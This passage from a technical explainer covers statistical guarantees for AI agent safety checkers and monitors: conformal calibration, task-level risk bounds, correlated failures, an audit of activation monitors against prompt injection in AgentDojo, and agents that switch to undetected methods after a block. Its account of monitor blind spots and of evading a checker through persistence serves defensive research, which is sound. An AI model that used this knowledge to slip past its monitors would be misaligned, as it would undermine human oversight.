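With 19 calibration examples, the checker misses any one unsafe action with probability 5%. Over ten unsafe actions, the chance of at least one miss is 10/29, or 34.5%, compared with 40.1% under independence. The expected number of misses is 0.5 either way, so when misses do occur, there tend to be more of them. The exact distribution in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* gives these probabilities:

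| Misses in ten unsafe actions | Shared threshold | Independent misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.5% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 23.4% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| 3 or more | 3.3% | 1.2% |

Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023) prove in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* that the ranks of the future cases follow a *Pólya urn*. For the checker, the urn starts with 19 white balls for catches and one black ball for a miss. After each draw, we return the ball and add another of the same colour. The first action gets through with probability 1/20. If it does, the next gets through with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, because the miss is evidence that the threshold is too high. If the checker catches the first action, the next gets through with probability 1/21.

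A longer task needs a larger calibration set. For a 95% chance of no misses among 100 unsafe actions, n/(n + 100) must be at least 0.95, so n must be at least 1,900. In general, a 95% chance requires 19 unsafe calibration examples for every unsafe action the agent may propose. The union bound would require 1,999 examples for the same 100 actions, so knowing the exact form of the dependence reduces the number needed by only about 5%. The threshold is also very strict, because with 1,900 examples it is the lowest of their scores, and the chance of missing any one unsafe action is only 1 in 1,901. As with the DNA screener, a single unsafe example with a mistakenly low score could make the checker flag almost everything.

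In a large deployment, limiting the number of misses is more realistic than promising none. With 999 calibration examples and a 5% target, 1,000 later unsafe actions produce 50 misses on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the misses were independent, the standard deviation would be about 7. The extra uncertainty comes from the calibration set, so more actions don't remove it. Keeping the long-run miss rate within one percentage point of 5%, with 95% probability, takes 1,806 calibration examples.

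### From the miss rate to the risk of a task

Most proposed actions are safe, so the risk of a task also depends on how often the agent proposes unsafe ones. Suppose a task has at most N actions and on average a share r of the proposals are unsafe. If a high-confidence certificate limits the miss rate to α, then

P(the task includes an executed unsafe action) ≤ N · r · α + δ

If the certificate is correct, each proposed action is both unsafe and missed with probability at most rα on average, so by the union bound the probability of at least one such miss in N actions is at most Nrα. The δ term covers the chance that the certificate is wrong. The actions need not be independent, but the unsafe ones must come from the same source as the calibration examples.

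If an agent takes 50 actions per task, 1 in 500 actions is unsafe, and α and δ are both 5%, the first term is 50 × 0.002 × 0.05, or 0.5%, and the total is 5.5%. Most of that total is δ, but the calibration either succeeded or failed once, for all tasks together. Reporting the two numbers separately is therefore more informative: with 95% confidence, at most 0.5% of tasks will include an executed unsafe action. That allows up to 50 such tasks in 10,000. Reducing this to one would require a miss limit of 0.1%, and so at least 2,995 unsafe calibration examples.

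The share r must be estimated separately. If people check 1,500 randomly chosen proposals and find none unsafe, r is below 0.2% with 95% confidence, and this estimate's error probability must be added to δ. An attack that raises r makes the estimate invalid and increases the first term in proportion. CORA's limit for phone agents combines r and α in one number, so a 5% limit per proposed action would allow an average of 2.5 harmful actions in a 50-action task.

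### When two checks fail on the same cases

Li measured how errors combine in a two-stage security system. A language model first classifies network traffic, for example as normal or as a denial-of-service attack, and then identifies the variant of the attack. Each stage returns a set of plausible labels, calibrated to leave out the correct one at most 5% of the time. By the union bound, both sets should contain the correct label in at least 90% of cases.

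Across 12 combinations of model and data set, both sets were correct in 92.7% of cases on average. The lowest figure was 89.4%, which is within ordinary calibration noise. On one data set, failures at the two stages were almost unrelated, while on the other their average correlation was 0.58. Using a different model for the second stage barely changed the correlation, so the same inputs were difficult for different models. An engineer therefore can't assume that two checkers will fail independently because they use different models.

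Positive correlation between failures lowers the task's failure rate if any single failure ruins the task, but raises it if harm requires every stage to fail. Li gives an example with two stages that each fail 5% of the time and have a correlation of about 0.3. If either failure ruins the task, the task fails 8.3% of the time, compared with 9.75% under independence. If the second stage is a backup and harm requires both to fail, the rate is 1.7% instead of 0.25%, almost seven times as high. Using two checkers on the same action can therefore add much less protection than we would expect from multiplying their miss rates.

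The union bound also holds only on average over calibrations. To certify a particular system, Li counted how often the whole chain failed on labelled test cases and calculated a Clopper-Pearson bound. With a small test sample, this bound averaged 12.4%, higher than the 10% from the union bound. With 3,500 cases from one data set and 1,376 from the other, it fell to 8.6%. An auditor who had only separate bounds for each stage and for their overlap would get 9.9%, so recording the outcome of the whole chain allows a tighter bound.

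None of these bounds held on a different network. When Li calibrated the first stage on one data set and applied it to the other, the returned set left out the correct label in every case, although one model's most likely label was still correct 78% of the time. The models had been almost certain about familiar traffic, so calibration had excluded any label with slightly less confidence. But nearly all the sets were empty, which a system can detect without knowing the correct label, so it can send those cases to a person.

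### Calibrating on complete runs

A developer can treat a complete run of the agent as one case instead of adding up the risks of its individual actions. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) does this for agents that retrieve documents, call tools and then write an answer. A run includes the user's request, every action, everything the tools return and the final answer.

Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, and the noisy-OR rule from the fire alarm combines the step scores into one score for the run. The system accepts runs that score below a threshold and intervenes in the rest by declining to answer, repeating the retrieval or asking a person. During calibration, reviewers or automatic tests label each step, and a run counts as failed if any step failed. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a failed run and 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control chooses the threshold by the same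 rule as in CORA, with complete runs in place of single actions. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the probability that it fails and the system accepts it is at most α. Like CORA's guarantee, this one is pooled, so a developer who wants to limit the share of failed runs that the system accepts should calibrate on failed runs alone.

Steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, because the proof reorders only complete runs, not the steps inside them. For example, a bad document can cause a bad tool call, which can cause a bad answer. Every run contributes one loss, however many steps it has, so the bound doesn't grow with the length of the task. But this also means that 1,000 steps from 20 runs count as only 20 calibration cases.

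Noisy-OR also penalises long runs. Fifty steps that each score 0.05 give a combined score of 0.92, even if nothing is wrong. The threshold stays valid, but the system may stop many long, successful runs. One advantage is that the combined score never falls as steps accumulate, so the system can stop a run as soon as the score reaches the threshold, as the July 2026 conversation monitor does, and reach the same decision as it would at the end. Stopping early prevents harm only if the score crosses the threshold before the agent does something irreversible.

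### Upstream failures and drift

Opoku and Banahene argue that developers should not calibrate on final answers alone, because an answer can look sound even when the agent based it on the wrong document. Suppose the system accepts visibly wrong answers in 3% of runs and sound-looking answers with an earlier failure in another 6%. Developers who count only the visibly wrong answers will estimate the risk at 3% when the full figure is 9%.

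The fix is to count the hidden failures in the calibration loss. Conformal risk control then works with any score, even one computed from the final answer alone. But a score that can't detect early failures will lead to more interventions, just as the noisy grasping scores led to more false alarms.

Opoku and Banahene tested their method on simulated and scripted agents, using tasks harder than those used for calibration. The table shows the share of all runs that both failed and were accepted, for which the target was 8%. The "fixed" rule calibrates once on whole runs, while the full method also gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones.

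| Experiment | Final answer only | Whole run, fixed | Full ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool use | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Retrieval from public texts | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scripted question answering | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Live retrieval and tool use | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

In the last experiment, an agent built from simple programs, without a language model, searched real passages and used a counting tool. Retrieval failed in 91.4% of the harder tasks, so few runs should have been accepted. The full method intervened in 86.4% of these tasks and accepted the other 13.6%, made up of 5.5 percentage points of failures and 8.1 of successes. It stopped at least 94% of the failed runs and accepted nearly all the successful ones. But about 40% of the runs it accepted had failed. A user would be unlikely to guess this from the 5.5% risk, which is a share of all runs.

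The theorem covers only the fixed rule, which exceeded its limit by almost 15 percentage points because the harder tasks were not exchangeable with the calibration runs. For the full method, Opoku and Banahene prove a second bound that adds a penalty for the difference between current and calibration runs. They assume that runs with similar recorded features have similar failure rates, and the developer has to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with those features.

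In a separate test of this penalty, the estimated margin, including sampling error, had a median of 67.5 percentage points, while the observed risk was 0.3%. Subtracting a margin that large from an 8% limit leaves no allowable risk. The margin is still useful as a signal to collect new runs, which is how Opoku and Banahene recommend using it.

### An audit of activation monitors

Some monitors read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests whether such monitors work as alarms for agents. Its thresholds limit false alarms, so they don't guarantee how many unsafe cases the monitors catch.

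The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by a tool contains instructions from an attacker. The agent was the open model Qwen2.5-7B, which attempted each case ten times with random variation. After the agent read the injected text, the monitor predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal.

One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole input, had an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. But at the threshold for 5% false alarms, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, and at the threshold for 10% it detected four.

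These results are compatible because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor uses only one. To keep false alarms low, that threshold has to be above nearly all the safe cases, and a few of those scored very high. It must be much higher for whole cases than for single attempts, because a case counts as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts sets off the monitor. A 5% false-alarm rate per attempt would become 40.1% over ten independent attempts, by the same formula as for misses.

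The other monitors also exceeded the 10% limit on false alarms. The main activation monitor gave false alarms on 14 of 75 safe cases, or 18.7%. A monitor that used only text, and one that combined text with activations, each gave 15, or 20.0%. Gao had set these thresholds on 100 separate cases, with 95% confidence that the rate would be at most 10%. The urn calculation gives a probability of only 0.17% for 14 or more false alarms if the calibration and test cases came from the same source, so the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases.

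In another test, with an agent that used customer-management software through a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 10% with 95% confidence requires 29 cases, and limiting it to 5% requires 59, so no threshold qualified and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention because a false-alarm rate of zero is uninformative when the monitor cannot raise alarms. With too little data, a checker calibrated to limit misses flags everything, whereas one calibrated to limit false alarms passes everything. In the second case, the developer needs some other protection until more data are available.

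The audit doesn't show that activation monitors are poor detectors in general. The AgentDojo test covered one attack and one model, and its 38 unsafe cases fell just short of the 40 Gao had set as a minimum. Monitors that combined activations with text did better on two other tasks. At the 5% setting, they detected 64% of high-stakes user requests and 72% of the requests a model would later refuse. Their AUROCs were 0.96 and 0.93, close to the 0.92 of the monitor that detected nothing. Developers should therefore judge a monitor by its detection rate at the threshold they will use.

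### When the agent reacts to a block

All these calculations assume that the checker doesn't change what the agent proposes, but an agent whose action is blocked will often try another way to finish the task. Its next proposal then depends on the threshold, as an attacker's rewritten prompt does, so it is not exchangeable with calibration actions recorded without the checker.

Suppose an agent has two ways to do something harmful. It tries method A first in 95% of harmful tasks and method B in 5%, and the checker always catches A and always misses B. On recorded first attempts, the miss rate is 5%. With the checker running, the agent switches to B whenever A fails, which only requires persistence, not an intent to evade the checker. In 100 harmful tasks, the checker catches 95 attempts with A and misses 100 with B. Its miss rate per proposal is about 51%, and every task ends in harm.

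*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies this kind of feedback in general. Deploying a predictor changes people's behaviour and therefore the data, so a guarantee calibrated beforehand need not hold for the new data. The paper looks for guarantees at a stable point, where the predictor is already the best one for the data its use produces. The problem recurs in systems that keep learning. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that each new policy (a rule for choosing actions) depends on past observations and determines which data come next, so the observations are generally not exchangeable.

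*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the calibration data to correct for the way the new policy was chosen. Calculating the weights requires knowing how much more or less likely each action has become. A developer may know this for a policy with explicit probabilities, but can hardly know it for an agent that invents a new workaround. Reweighting cannot help if the workaround never occurred in the calibration data, as with an attack type that a red team never tried.

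*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) instead adds a safety margin for a robot moving among others who react to it. After each policy change, the method widens the robot's safety distance by the size of the change multiplied by a constant that bounds how strongly the others can react. It then collects data under the new policy and recalibrates. The equivalent for a checker is to lower its threshold by the largest drop in an unsafe action's score that the agent's adaptation could cause. Physical limits on movement can justify such a constant, but nobody has a comparable limit on how far rewording a command can change a language model's score.

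A simpler solution is to end the run at the first flag and hand it to a person. Like the quadcopter before its first alert, the agent behaves as it did during calibration until that flag, so a guarantee calibrated on complete runs still applies. But every false alarm stops a task. If the checker flags 1% of safe actions and these errors are independent, it will interrupt 39% of safe 50-action tasks.

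If the agent must be allowed to continue after a block, the developer can certify the whole system with the checker running, much as with whole attack campaigns. The developer fixes the threshold, gives the agent tasks that tempt it to cause harm, and counts the tasks that end in harm after all retries. This count includes what happens after a block. The loss in ToolChain-CRC leaves that out because it treats every intervention as harmless. The developer must clear the agent's memory between tasks, or what the agent learns from a block in one task will affect the next.

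Choosing among several thresholds this way requires Learn-then-Test. Conformal risk control assumes that a stricter threshold never increases harm, which may not hold if the stricter threshold pushes the agent from a visible method to a hidden one. Each threshold also needs its own runs, because changing it changes what the agent does next. With five candidate thresholds, a 5% limit and 95% confidence overall, each threshold needs at least 90 tasks without harm, or 450 tasks in total.
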